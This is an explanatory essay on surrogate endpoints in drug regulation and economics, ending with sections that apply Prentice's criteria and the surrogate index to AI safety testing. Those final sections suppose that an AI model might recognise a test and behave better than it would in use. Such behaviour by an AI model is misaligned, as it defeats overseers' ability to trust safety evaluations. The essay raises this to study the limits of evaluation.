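The drug bevacizumab illustrates the difference. In a large colorectal cancer trial, adding it to chemotherapy lengthened median progression-free survival from 6.2 to 10.6 months and median survival from 15.6 to 20.3 months. In the E2100 breast cancer trial, adding it doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months, but median survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that chance could explain. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin,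 Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the FDA approved the drug for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew the approval in 2011. Further trials had found a smaller delay in progression than expected and no gain in survival.

Two trials can't establish a trial-level association, and later data have weakened the colorectal half of the contrast. Buyse and colleagues' 2022 review reports an R² of 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) from 10 colorectal trials with 1,744 patients, run when the only treatments available after progression were based on the drug fluorouracil. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found an R² of 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). Better treatments after progression could account for much of the fall, since they affect how long patients live but not when their cancer first grows. Across 101 trials, Ciani and colleagues found that neither progression-free survival nor the two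 other markers they studied reached the average R² of 0.60 that common grading schemes require. They warned that associations from selected settings may not hold for other classes of drug or later rounds of treatment.

Surrogates can work in some breast cancers. Buyse and colleagues analysed 8 trials with 21,480 patients who had early tumours with high levels of a protein called HER2 and took drugs against it after surgery. Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), after the analysts left out one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so the marker could roughly halve the wait for a result.

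### Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and HIV

*Surrogate endpoints in trials* lists blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and the amount of HIV in the blood among the markers that regulators have used to approve drugs. Trials that counted illness or deaths support all three.

The evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate includes trials of drugs that work in very different ways, such as diuretics, which make the kidneys shed salt and water, and calcium channel blockers, which relax the arteries. Across more than a hundred trials, lowering systolic pressure by 10 mm Hg reduced major cardiovascular events by about a fifth. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* uses a pooled analysis of blood pressure trials as its model for justifying a surrogate, because the analysis relates treatments' effects on pressure to their effects on cardiovascular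 events and deaths.

For LDL, the best evidence comes from statins. In pooled data from 26 trials, each reduction of 1 mmol/L lowered the rate of major vascular events by about a fifth. LDL has since passed the same test with two other classes of drug. Ezetimibe, which blocks the absorption of cholesterol from the gut, reduced the rate of cardiovascular events over seven years from 34.7 to 32.7 percent in a trial of 18,144 patients who were already taking a statin. Evolocumab, an antibody that helps the liver clear LDL, reduced the rate from 11.3 to 9.8 percent in a trial of 27,564 patients.

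These results support LDL as a surrogate for heart attacks and strokes, but neither trial found fewer deaths. Evolocumab's benefit was only about half of what would be expected from the statin trials for such a large fall in LDL, perhaps because its trial lasted little more than two years. Evacetrapib also lowered LDL but did not reduce cardiovascular events, so even this marker needs to be tested again for each new class of drug.

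HIV viral load has the most direct rationale as a marker, because the virus causes the disease. In ACTG 320, a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding indinavir to two older drugs suppressed the virus much more effectively than the older drugs alone. Six percent of patients given all three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those given only the older two.

### How many markers have passed?

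Most markers have much less evidence behind them. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) examined 37 markers that the FDA lists as acceptable for approving drugs for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis of trials relating effects on the marker to effects on patients. For the other 15, they found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 marker-outcome pairs. Of the 59 pairs with a reported correlation or R², only 10 had at least one result that the reviewers classed as strong, meaning a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R² of at least 0.72. The Institute for Progress interprets the study as showing consistently strong associations for 3 of the 15 markers.

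About 8 percent of the 37 markers have clearly passed. Most of the rest have never had a published test, so they can't be counted as failures.

Results in cancer are similar. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 FDA cancer drug approvals between 1992 and 2019 that relied on surrogates. For 61 percent, the reviewers found no documented correlation between the marker and survival. The correlation was high for 5 percent, medium for 2 percent and poor for 16 percent, and it varied between studies for 17 percent. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) covered 63 studies across 20 types of cancer. The association between tumour shrinkage and survival varied widely, even within a study, and showed no clear pattern by type of cancer.

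Researchers also disagree about what counts as passing. The German agency IQWiG gives its highest rating only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85, which is an R² of about 0.72. Buyse and colleagues consider disease-free survival good enough to use in HER2-positive breast cancer, but it would narrowly miss that rating.

Some researchers have accepted much weaker evidence. Belin and colleagues examined 91 studies of progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival, and 47 of them concluded that it was valid. Only 24 of those 47 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 had no result that Belin and colleagues accepted as numerical support. Many of the 91 studies compared the wrong quantities, such as the median times to progression and death in each group of patients, instead of the effects of treatment on those times.

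Agencies that decide whether to pay for drugs often have little evidence to support a surrogate. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* reviewed 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England. The appraisals cited randomised trials to support 11 of the 37 surrogates involved, observational studies for 7, clinical opinion for 12, and no evidence for the other 7.

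### Do trials with surrogates exaggerate benefits?

Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, compared 84 trials that used a surrogate with 101 similar trials that measured how patients felt, functioned or survived. The treatment did better than the control in 62 percent of the surrogate trials and 37 percent of the others. Among trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the average effect was 47 percent larger with a surrogate (95 percent interval 7 to 101 percent). More of the surrogate trials took place at a single centre, and after the team adjusted for this, the difference fell to 28 percent (−4 to 72 percent), which chance could explain.

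The two groups of trials tested different treatments, so the comparison doesn't show that surrogates overstate any one drug's benefit. A drug may also change a marker more than the outcome because the outcome has other causes. Following the same drugs from marker to outcome would be more informative, but such data are scarce. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* also found larger effects in the surrogate trials that led to approval, but it compared them with only three later trials that measured patient outcomes.

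Ciani and colleagues add, without giving a count, that the complete surrogate failures sceptics often cite "remain relatively rare". Nobody can be sure how rare they are, because so many markers are untested, but disasters like CAST are a poor guide to the average marker.

### More surrogates or fewer?

The Institute for Progress wants more markers to reach the standard of blood pressure. It cites an estimate that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent, and argues that slow trials steer money away from diseases that take years to kill. Its main complaint is that regulators leave old markers in use with too little scrutiny and make new ones wait too long. A project to qualify bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials began in 2013 and succeeded only in December 2025, although researchers already had decades of trial data. Only four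 other surrogates were then in the same programme.

Fluoride increased bone density without preventing fractures. That is a good reason to use bone density as a marker only for drugs that build normal bone, but one failed drug does not disqualify it for those.

Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, argue that the use of surrogates in cancer is widespread, growing and often beyond what regulators' own guidance allows. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) argues that trials should use survival, quality of life or both as their main endpoints. It says surrogates save relatively little time and cites a review in which later evidence showed a survival gain for only 14 percent of cancer drug approvals based on surrogates.

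Critics can fairly cite that figure to show how little doctors know about these drugs, but it probably understates how many work. A trial may miss a gain in survival because it is too small to detect a modest one, or because patients in the control group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows.

How much time a marker can save depends on the disease. In advanced ovarian cancer, most patients died within a year of progression, so Buyse and colleagues thought that even their well-supported marker would save only a modest amount of time. In HER2-positive breast cancer, a marker could save seven years, which is a much stronger reason to accept some uncertainty. Both camps object to markers that stay in use without evidence from trials. They differ mainly on whether to invest in validating better markers or to make trials wait for the true endpoint.

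## What do regulators do with a marker that is only plausible?

In the United States, accelerated approval allows the FDA to let a company sell a drug because it improves a marker, even if the marker lacks good trial evidence. The company must then find out whether the drug helps patients.

### How accelerated approval works

1. The company develops a drug for a serious disease with few good treatments.
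2. It shows that the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For regular approval the surrogate must be "known to predict" one, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*.
3. The FDA approves the drug, and the company describes the remaining uncertainty on the label.
4. The company runs a confirmatory trial.
5. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

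The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 because people with HIV were dying while they waited for trials to finish. The route worked well for indinavir, which the FDA approved in March 1996 because it lowered the amount of virus and raised CD4 counts. About a year later, the ACTG 320 trial confirmed that patients benefited.

Most later uses have been in other diseases. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Cancer drugs now receive 85 percent of accelerated approvals, according to Fortune (2024).

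### Four levels of endpoint

Fleming and Powers rank endpoints by how much they reveal about benefit to patients. The examples here come from cases already described.

| Level | Endpoint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive | Death or stroke |
| 2 | A validated surrogate | Blood pressure, for established classes of blood-pressure drug |
| 3 | An unvalidated surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | The amount of HIV in the blood, when the FDA approved indinavir |
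| 4 | A correlate that shows only that the drug has some biological effect | Hematocrit in kidney failure |

Regular approval is meant for drugs that succeed at the first two levels, and accelerated approval for drugs that succeed at level 3. A level 4 marker should not be enough for either. To count as level 3, a marker should reflect the main path by which the disease harms patients, and the drug's effect on it should be large and lasting. There should also be good reason to think the drug does no serious harm by another path.

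Nobody can settle these points from the marker data alone, so drawing the line between levels 3 and 4 takes judgement. The same would be true of grading claims about AI policy on this scale.

### Three approvals that ended

| Product | Marker | Accelerated approval | Confirmatory result | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab, for breast cancer | Progression-free survival | February 2008 | Late 2009, after 21 months | FDA revoked approval in November 2011 |
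| Makena, for preterm birth | Birth before 37 weeks | February 2011 | March 2019, after 8 years | FDA withdrew approval in April 2023 |
| Aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease | Amyloid plaque in the brain | June 2021 | None | Company ended sales in November 2024 |

Bevacizumab delayed the progression of breast cancer by about six months in the E2100 trial, but by only about one to three months in two later trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1. None of the three showed a clear gain in survival. The drug also caused serious side effects, including bleeding, severe high blood pressure and perforations of the gut. The FDA proposed withdrawing the breast cancer approval in December 2010, but the manufacturer contested this, and the FDA took almost another year to withdraw it. The drug stayed on sale for other cancers. *Accelerated approval in oncology*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory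 staff, describes an FDA review of 93 accelerated cancer approvals. Companies had voluntarily withdrawn four of them after failed trials, and bevacizumab's was the only one the FDA had to withdraw itself.

Makena is a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. In the 463-woman trial behind its approval, about 37 percent of those on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. The FDA accepted the reduction in early births as a surrogate for the health of the babies. The confirmatory trial, in about 1,700 women, found almost no difference between the groups. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0 percent of the Makena group and 11.5 percent of the placebo group, and 5.6 percent of babies in the Makena group died or had serious complications, compared with 5.0 percent in the placebo group.

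In its confirmatory trial, Makena failed on both the marker and the true endpoint. This is a good reason to distrust a single trial, but it is not evidence that later births fail to make babies healthier. The company argued that the women in the confirmatory trial, most of whom lived outside the United States, were at lower risk. FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but it stayed on sale during the dispute and was on the market for 12 years in all.

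Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two identical large trials in 2019 because they seemed unlikely to succeed. Biogen then analysed the full data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than patients on placebo, while those in the other had done no better than placebo. Yet the drug had removed more than half of the amyloid plaque in both trials. The FDA's outside advisers opposed approval, and three of them resigned when the agency granted it anyway. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that a congressional inquiry raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around weak evidence of benefit.

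The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year and carried a substantial risk of brain swelling. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in trials, and few people took the drug. Biogen abandoned both the drug and the unfinished trial in January 2024, citing other priorities, so nobody learned whether the drug worked.

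Amyloid may still be a useful marker. The FDA granted accelerated approval to lecanemab, another drug that removes it, in January 2023. In a trial of about 1,800 patients, those on lecanemab declined 27 percent more slowly over 18 months than those on placebo, and the FDA converted the approval to a traditional one that July. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it.

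### How many approvals turn out to help patients?

Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of the accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 had become regular approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. But regular approval doesn't necessarily mean that patients live longer or better. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a study of 46 accelerated cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 percent of them to regular approval, but only 43 percent had evidence of longer survival or better quality of life.

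The gap exists partly because a confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Seven of the drugs in the wider study won regular approval because they shrank tumours. Cliff, one of the researchers, warns that the FDA loses much of its leverage once a drug converts to regular approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger analysis, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, which followed 90 accelerated cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020. Trials had found a survival benefit for 27 (30 percent) and no such benefit for 30, while the effect of the other 33 was unknown. Of the 57 with known results, 47 percent had been shown to lengthen life.

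Defenders of accelerated approval object to counting every drug without survival data as a disappointment. Their best example is imatinib (Gleevec), which the FDA approved in 2001 for chronic myeloid leukaemia based on three trials without control groups. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* points out that nobody has run or will run a randomised trial designed to show that imatinib extends life, although it turned a fatal disease into a manageable one. When a drug's effect is this large, doctors can see it by comparing patients with those treated in the past. But most cancer drugs have much smaller effects, which only a randomised trial could detect.

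### Surrogates on the regular route

Accelerated approval at least obliges a company to look for the true benefit, but many drugs judged on surrogates get regular approval instead and never face this obligation. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a 2026 JAMA study, which found that most adult cancer drug approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals, based on surrogates, for expanded uses of a drug. Similarly, in the review that Weir and Taylor cite, 105 of the 194 surrogate-based cancer approvals were regular.

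Regular approval does not guarantee that a surrogate has been validated, and few of the surrogates in that review had strong support. Eglovitch (2024), in *Study*, reports that the FDA also often requires no follow-up study when it grants regular approval on a surrogate to "breakthrough therapies", drugs it has singled out as especially promising. Drugs with the weakest formal status may therefore end up with better evidence than some fully approved drugs.

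### What changed after 2022?

A government inspector found in 2022 that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind schedule. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and the company has less reason to finish the trial because it is already earning money from the drug. Late that year, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. It lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, makes it faster to withdraw approval, and requires companies to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

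The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, requires the company to have a realistic completion date, show progress towards it and have begun enrolling patients, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The agency can grant exemptions. Many companies already began confirmatory trials before accelerated approval. They did so for 79 percent of 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to regular approval, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025).

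The FDA followed the new pattern in November 2026, when it granted accelerated approval to an injectable form of amivantamab for advanced head and neck cancer after tumours shrank in 42 percent of patients. The confirmatory trial was already running, as McCormick (2026) notes in *November FDA Approvals Bring New Options Across 5 Cancers*.

Other changes in 2026 pointed towards accepting less evidence before approval. In February the FDA published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments of very rare diseases, where a randomised trial is not feasible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) adds that Commissioner Marty Makary and senior official Vinay Prasad had just proposed making one trial plus supporting evidence the default even for common diseases.

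Makary resigned a few months later. In July the acting commissioner said that some policies Makary had set out in medical journal articles were not official (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). One of those articles was about plausible mechanisms, so it was unclear how far the agency would pursue the idea.

### What investigators should disclose

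Two guidelines from 2024 cover how investigators should describe trials that use a surrogate as the main endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* has nine items for the trial plan. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* has eleven for the published results. Of 109 trial reports from 2005 and 2006 that used a surrogate as the main endpoint, only 37 discussed whether it was valid.

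Under CONSORT-Surrogate, authors should state in the abstract and introduction that the main endpoint is a surrogate, and name the outcome it replaces. They should explain why they used it and give any evidence that it is valid for the trial's treatment, disease and population, or say that there is none. They should also say whether they chose the number of patients to detect an effect on the surrogate large enough to predict a real benefit. If they combine the surrogate with other outcomes in a single score, they should report each part.

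When interpreting the results, authors should discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to reveal harms, and how they plan to check the true endpoint. They should explain how other researchers can get the data, which could later help validate the surrogate. They should also report whether they told participants, before enrolment, that the treatment would be judged by a surrogate. The guideline team could not find a published report that did this well, and had to adapt an example.

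These guidelines make weak evidence easier to spot, but they don't forbid it. Investigators can follow every item without changing the trial's design, even if nobody has validated the marker they use.

### Is early access worth the risk?

Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably choose an uncertain drug now if they would die before a proven one arrived. Some have gained a great deal from early access. Merck estimates that accelerated approval brought its cancer drug pembrolizumab to patients about three years sooner. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to drugs through the 90 cancer approvals they studied gave about 179,000 Medicare patients a combined 76,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about five months each.

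The benefit was uneven. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain, while 41 of the 90 produced none and four seem to have shortened lives. About 31,000 breast cancer patients gained an average of 19 days. Early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. The estimates are rough, because Naci and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that drugs without survival data had no effect on survival, and they did not count improvements in quality of life.

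Whether early approval does more good than harm depends heavily on how quickly the FDA removes drugs that don't work. Suppose that a confirmatory trial takes three years, that the same number of patients take the drug each year, and that a good drug adds six months to each patient's life while a bad one takes away about five weeks (a tenth of a year). Early approval of a good drug helps three years' worth of patients who would otherwise have had to wait. Early approval of a bad one harms everyone who takes it until it leaves the market. If the FDA withdraws bad drugs after three years, early approval does more good than harm on average as long as the drug has at least a 17 percent chance of working. If withdrawal takes 12 years, as it did for Makena, the drug needs a 44 percent chance.

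Delay in confirmation also raises the cost. When Naci and colleagues limited early access in their analysis to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell by about a third, to $179,000. The stronger argument against accelerated approval is therefore that confirmation can be slow or never come. The 2022 law could partly address this if the FDA enforces the deadlines, but it would not help when confirmatory trials measure only another surrogate.

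## Can an effect be estimated before the outcome has ever been seen?

Regulators can usually learn from a confirmatory trial within a few years whether a drug helps patients. Economists who study schools or job training may wait decades, because they want to know how a programme affects people's working lives. In a working paper, later revised and published as *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to estimate such effects early. Their method can predict the long-term result of a new experiment from its short-term results, but only if researchers have already seen the long-term outcome in other people.

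### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from the new experiment and records who received the treatment and everyone's short-term results. The second comes from past records of other people and includes both their short-term results and their long-term outcomes.

1. Researchers use the past records to learn how several short-term results together predict the long-term outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
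2. They calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment, treated and untreated.
3. They subtract the average index in the untreated group from the average in the treated group. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose officials try smaller classes in randomly chosen schools and want to know how many more pupils will graduate. In past records, each extra point in maths raises a pupil's predicted chance of graduating by 0.5 percentage points, and each extra point in reading raises it by 1. If smaller classes improve maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

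The method requires two assumptions in addition to random assignment, or something close to it. As before, Z is the treatment and T is the long-term outcome. S now stands for several short-term results, and X stands for characteristics people had before treatment, such as age.

| Assumption | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogacy | The short-term results capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome | f(T ∣ S, X, Z) = f(T ∣ S, X) in the new experiment |
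| Comparability | The same short-term results mean the same long-term prospects in both datasets | f(T ∣ S, X) in the new experiment = f(T ∣ S, X) in the past records |

The first assumption is Prentice's fourth criterion, applied to several markers at once. The second also requires the past records to include people like everyone in the new experiment. Researchers can't test either assumption with the two datasets alone, because neither dataset shows both who was treated and what eventually happened to them.

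Using several markers makes the first assumption more plausible. Athey and colleagues imagine a company that judges adverts by how many people click on them. Clicks predicted purchases when the adverts were informative, but clickbait attracts people with no interest in the product. The company is less likely to be misled if it also measures how long visitors stay on its website. They suggest that using several different tests can similarly reduce "teaching to the test" in schools.

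### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the late 1980s. In Riverside county, 4,405 people were in the programme group and 1,040 in the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The team then pretended not to know the long-term results in Riverside. They used the records of 13,725 people from three other counties as their past data, ignoring who had been in the programme. The table compares the surrogate index with the simpler method of assuming the average effect so far will last.

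| Quarters of data used | Estimate if the early effect lasts (percentage points) | Estimate from the surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index's estimate was close to the true nine-year effect of 6.4 points. The simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's early benefits faded.

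The team had the real outcomes, so it could also test the assumptions. Once it accounted for six quarters of data, the programme had almost no remaining effect on employment (0.4 points, easily explained by chance), so surrogacy seemed to hold. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked 1.1 percentage points less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere, a gap about three times its standard error. The estimate was probably still accurate, because a gap that affects both arms equally cancels out when one arm is subtracted from the other. The gap would not have cancelled out if early jobs had led to lasting work more often in one county than in another.

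The estimate depended heavily on its assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, researchers could have concluded only that the effect was between −18.6 and 12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range would have been −7.6 to 19.4. In either case, they could not have said whether the programme helped or harmed people.

A researcher in 1990 also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore want economists to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in many studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that this would amount to checking the trial-level association.

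### How the method has done elsewhere

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the index on nine trials of programmes in poorer countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The trials had followed people for 5 to 20 years. The true effect averaged 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated it by an average of about 0.05, or roughly half. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers used each trial's own control group as the past records, which should have made comparability hold.

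They offer two explanations. First, the short-term results may have missed some of the ways a programme helped. Deworming, for example, might raise adult income by improving children's social skills as well as their schooling, but a study might measure only the schooling. Second, prediction models tend to pull predictions towards the average, which can shrink the predicted difference between the two arms.

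Indexes that predicted people's outcomes better did not give noticeably less biased estimates of the effect, even though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in the past records ranged from 0.02 to 0.92. Like a medical marker, an index may predict well because it reflects differences between people that the treatment does not change.

Bernard and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is safe only if the unmeasured effects go in the same direction as the measured ones. In CAST and the torcetrapib trial, they went in the opposite direction.

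The index can also be too high when one treatment is often followed by others. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that invests in its customers to increase their purchases. Customers who receive one investment often receive more later, and the later investments also raise purchases. An index built from these records credits all of that growth to the early signs, so it overestimates what a single new investment will achieve. The paper proposes removing the effect of the later investments from the records before building the index.

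In a study for Rethink Priorities, Bernard found no clear growth in error as predictions reached further ahead, over 20 years. He used eight of the nine trials, corrected for the average underestimate, and compared predictions of the same outcome made from earlier and later data. The squared error, measured in squared standard deviations, grew by 0.0009 a year (95 percent interval −0.0013 to 0.0031).

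Bernard then asked how much weight a sceptic should give to a prediction t years ahead. If the sceptic starts out expecting no effect, and true effects vary as much as they did in these trials, the weight is about

0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009 × t)

The weight falls to 10 percent after 561 years, but this estimate extrapolates centuries ahead from 20 years of data. Under other growth rates that Bernard tried, the weight took from 68 to 13,276 years to fall that far.

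The number of years may matter less than whether researchers have a marker close to the outcome. In an earlier talk, Bernard described using the index to predict whether cash payments to Colombian school students would affect their university education 12 years later. The index worked when the short-term results included whether students had enrolled in university by the eighth year. Without that measure, it wrongly predicted almost no effect from the one programme that had worked.

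Technology companies have more experience with such predictions than anyone else, because they run thousands of experiments on their users. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Conclusions from a surrogate index based on 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results about 95 percent of the time. However, the index identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that Netflix would have adopted based on the 63-day results.

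*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most from online platforms. The experts agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run, though some do. When Facebook stopped using some measures of content quality to rank posts for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years.

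The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest marker, a short-term version of the outcome itself, such as this week's visits when the outcome is visits in six months. They warned that this marker can predict poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event or the product is radically new. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme example of such an event, and the systems most likely to cause one may be radically new.

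Even researchers who have some long-term outcomes can overlook a serious error. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), Chen used an index of early signals to estimate how marketing emails affected purchases by 64,000 customers. The estimate was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 7 percent of the time. Yet a statistical check for this kind of error detected it in only 11 percent of repeated tests. In Hung and Chen's *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), hidden differences between people also biased the standard index for Job Corps, another training programme.

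### Would a safety test meet Prentice's criteria?

Neither Prentice's criteria nor the surrogate index was designed for AI catastrophe, so applying them to it is an extrapolation. Suppose models trained with a developer's new method misbehave less often in tests.

| Prentice's criterion | What it means here | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The treatment affects the true endpoint | The new method changes the chance of a catastrophe | No |
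| 2. The treatment affects the marker | The new method reduces misbehaviour in tests | Yes |
| 3. The marker predicts the true endpoint | A catastrophe is less likely when models misbehave less in tests | No |
| 4. Once the marker is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the true endpoint | Models with the same test results are equally dangerous, whichever method trained them | No, but evidence could count against it |

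To check the first criterion directly, researchers would need many worlds. If the new method cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent, they would need about 430 in each arm of a trial, according to the formula used earlier for heart drugs.

The second criterion is much easier, because the developer can train models with both methods and give them the same tests. But testing a claim about the method takes several training runs, just as testing a claim about a drug takes several patients. Asking one model 10,000 questions measures that model precisely but doesn't show whether the method would work as well on another.

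The third criterion fails for lack of data, and the surrogate index can't help. It would have to learn from past records how test results predict catastrophe, but those records contain no catastrophes. A model fitted to them would predict a zero chance of catastrophe for every test result. It would therefore estimate that neither safety measures nor reckless decisions change the risk.

The fourth criterion is doubtful even in principle, because misbehaviour in a test would not itself cause a catastrophe. It is at best a symptom of whatever in the model might cause one, and a training method could remove the symptom and leave the cause. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) treats this situation, where researchers can measure only stand-ins for the real link between treatment and outcome, as one of the hard cases for any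 surrogate.

Developers could still find evidence against the fourth criterion. Suppose models trained by the old and new methods misbehave equally often in tests, but those trained by the new method cause twice as much trouble for customers. The tests would be missing some effect of the new method. But even if both caused customers equal trouble, the models might still differ in how likely they were to cause a catastrophe.

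### How AI catastrophe differs from a drug trial

Besides the lack of past catastrophes, AI strategy differs from drug trials in that one developer's choices can affect other developers and their customers. A drug trial can compare patients because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's heart. Statistical methods for trials, including those Chen tested, assume that participants don't affect one another. But if one AI company adopts a safer training method and its rival does not, a catastrophe caused by the rival would harm the customers of both. The rival might also respond to the first company's caution by speeding up.

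The third difference is that most AI policies are not assigned at random. A developer can randomly choose which models to train with a new method, but governments pass laws for political reasons, often after something has gone wrong, and companies may delay a model because it already looks dangerous. A simple comparison could then make laws and delays look harmful because they occur where the risk is greatest, or helpful because the most careful companies adopt them. Statistical adjustment may not solve this. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which researchers could check several non-randomized methods against the true effect of showing more adverts. The methods often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

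Finally, the subjects may react to being measured. Unlike a tumour, an AI model might recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Companies can react too, by training models on material that resembles the tests. The usual remedy is to add more markers, but this works only if the markers fail in different ways. Measuring time spent on a website as well as clicks exposes clickbait, because a trick that attracts clicks doesn't keep people reading. But a model that could recognise tests in general might behave better on all of them, so adding more tests might not expose the problem.

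### What could stand in for the missing catastrophes?

Strategists might learn from smaller AI harms, from the history of other technologies, or from expert judgement. Each requires an assumption not needed in a drug trial with enough patients.

Smaller harms, such as fraud or dangerous advice, are the only substitute that would let developers use the surrogate index as intended. Developers could learn from past models how test results relate to harm in the first year of use, predict the effect of a new training method, and check the prediction a year later. They would have data on far fewer models than the 13,725 people in the job-training study, but they could improve the index with each release.

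To apply the result to catastrophe, strategists must also assume that whatever reduces small harms also reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Small harms and catastrophes might have different causes. A good record on small harms could even increase the danger if it persuaded companies to give AI systems control over more important things.

Two fairly strong links do not guarantee a strong link overall. Suppose that, across many safety measures, effects on test results have a correlation of 0.7 with effects on small harms, and effects on small harms have a correlation of 0.7 with effects on the chance of a catastrophe. The correlation between effects on test results and effects on the chance of a catastrophe could still be anywhere from about zero to 1.

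Other technologies have caused disasters that people can study, such as the many plane crashes examined by air safety investigators. Using this history requires a version of comparability, that early warning signs and safety rules have the same relationship to disaster in AI as in the older technology. This would fail if advanced AI broke sharply with earlier trends, which would also make small harms from today's models a poor guide. The historical record also favours optimism, because people can study only technologies that did not wipe them out. It would contain no extinctions even if some past risks had been high.

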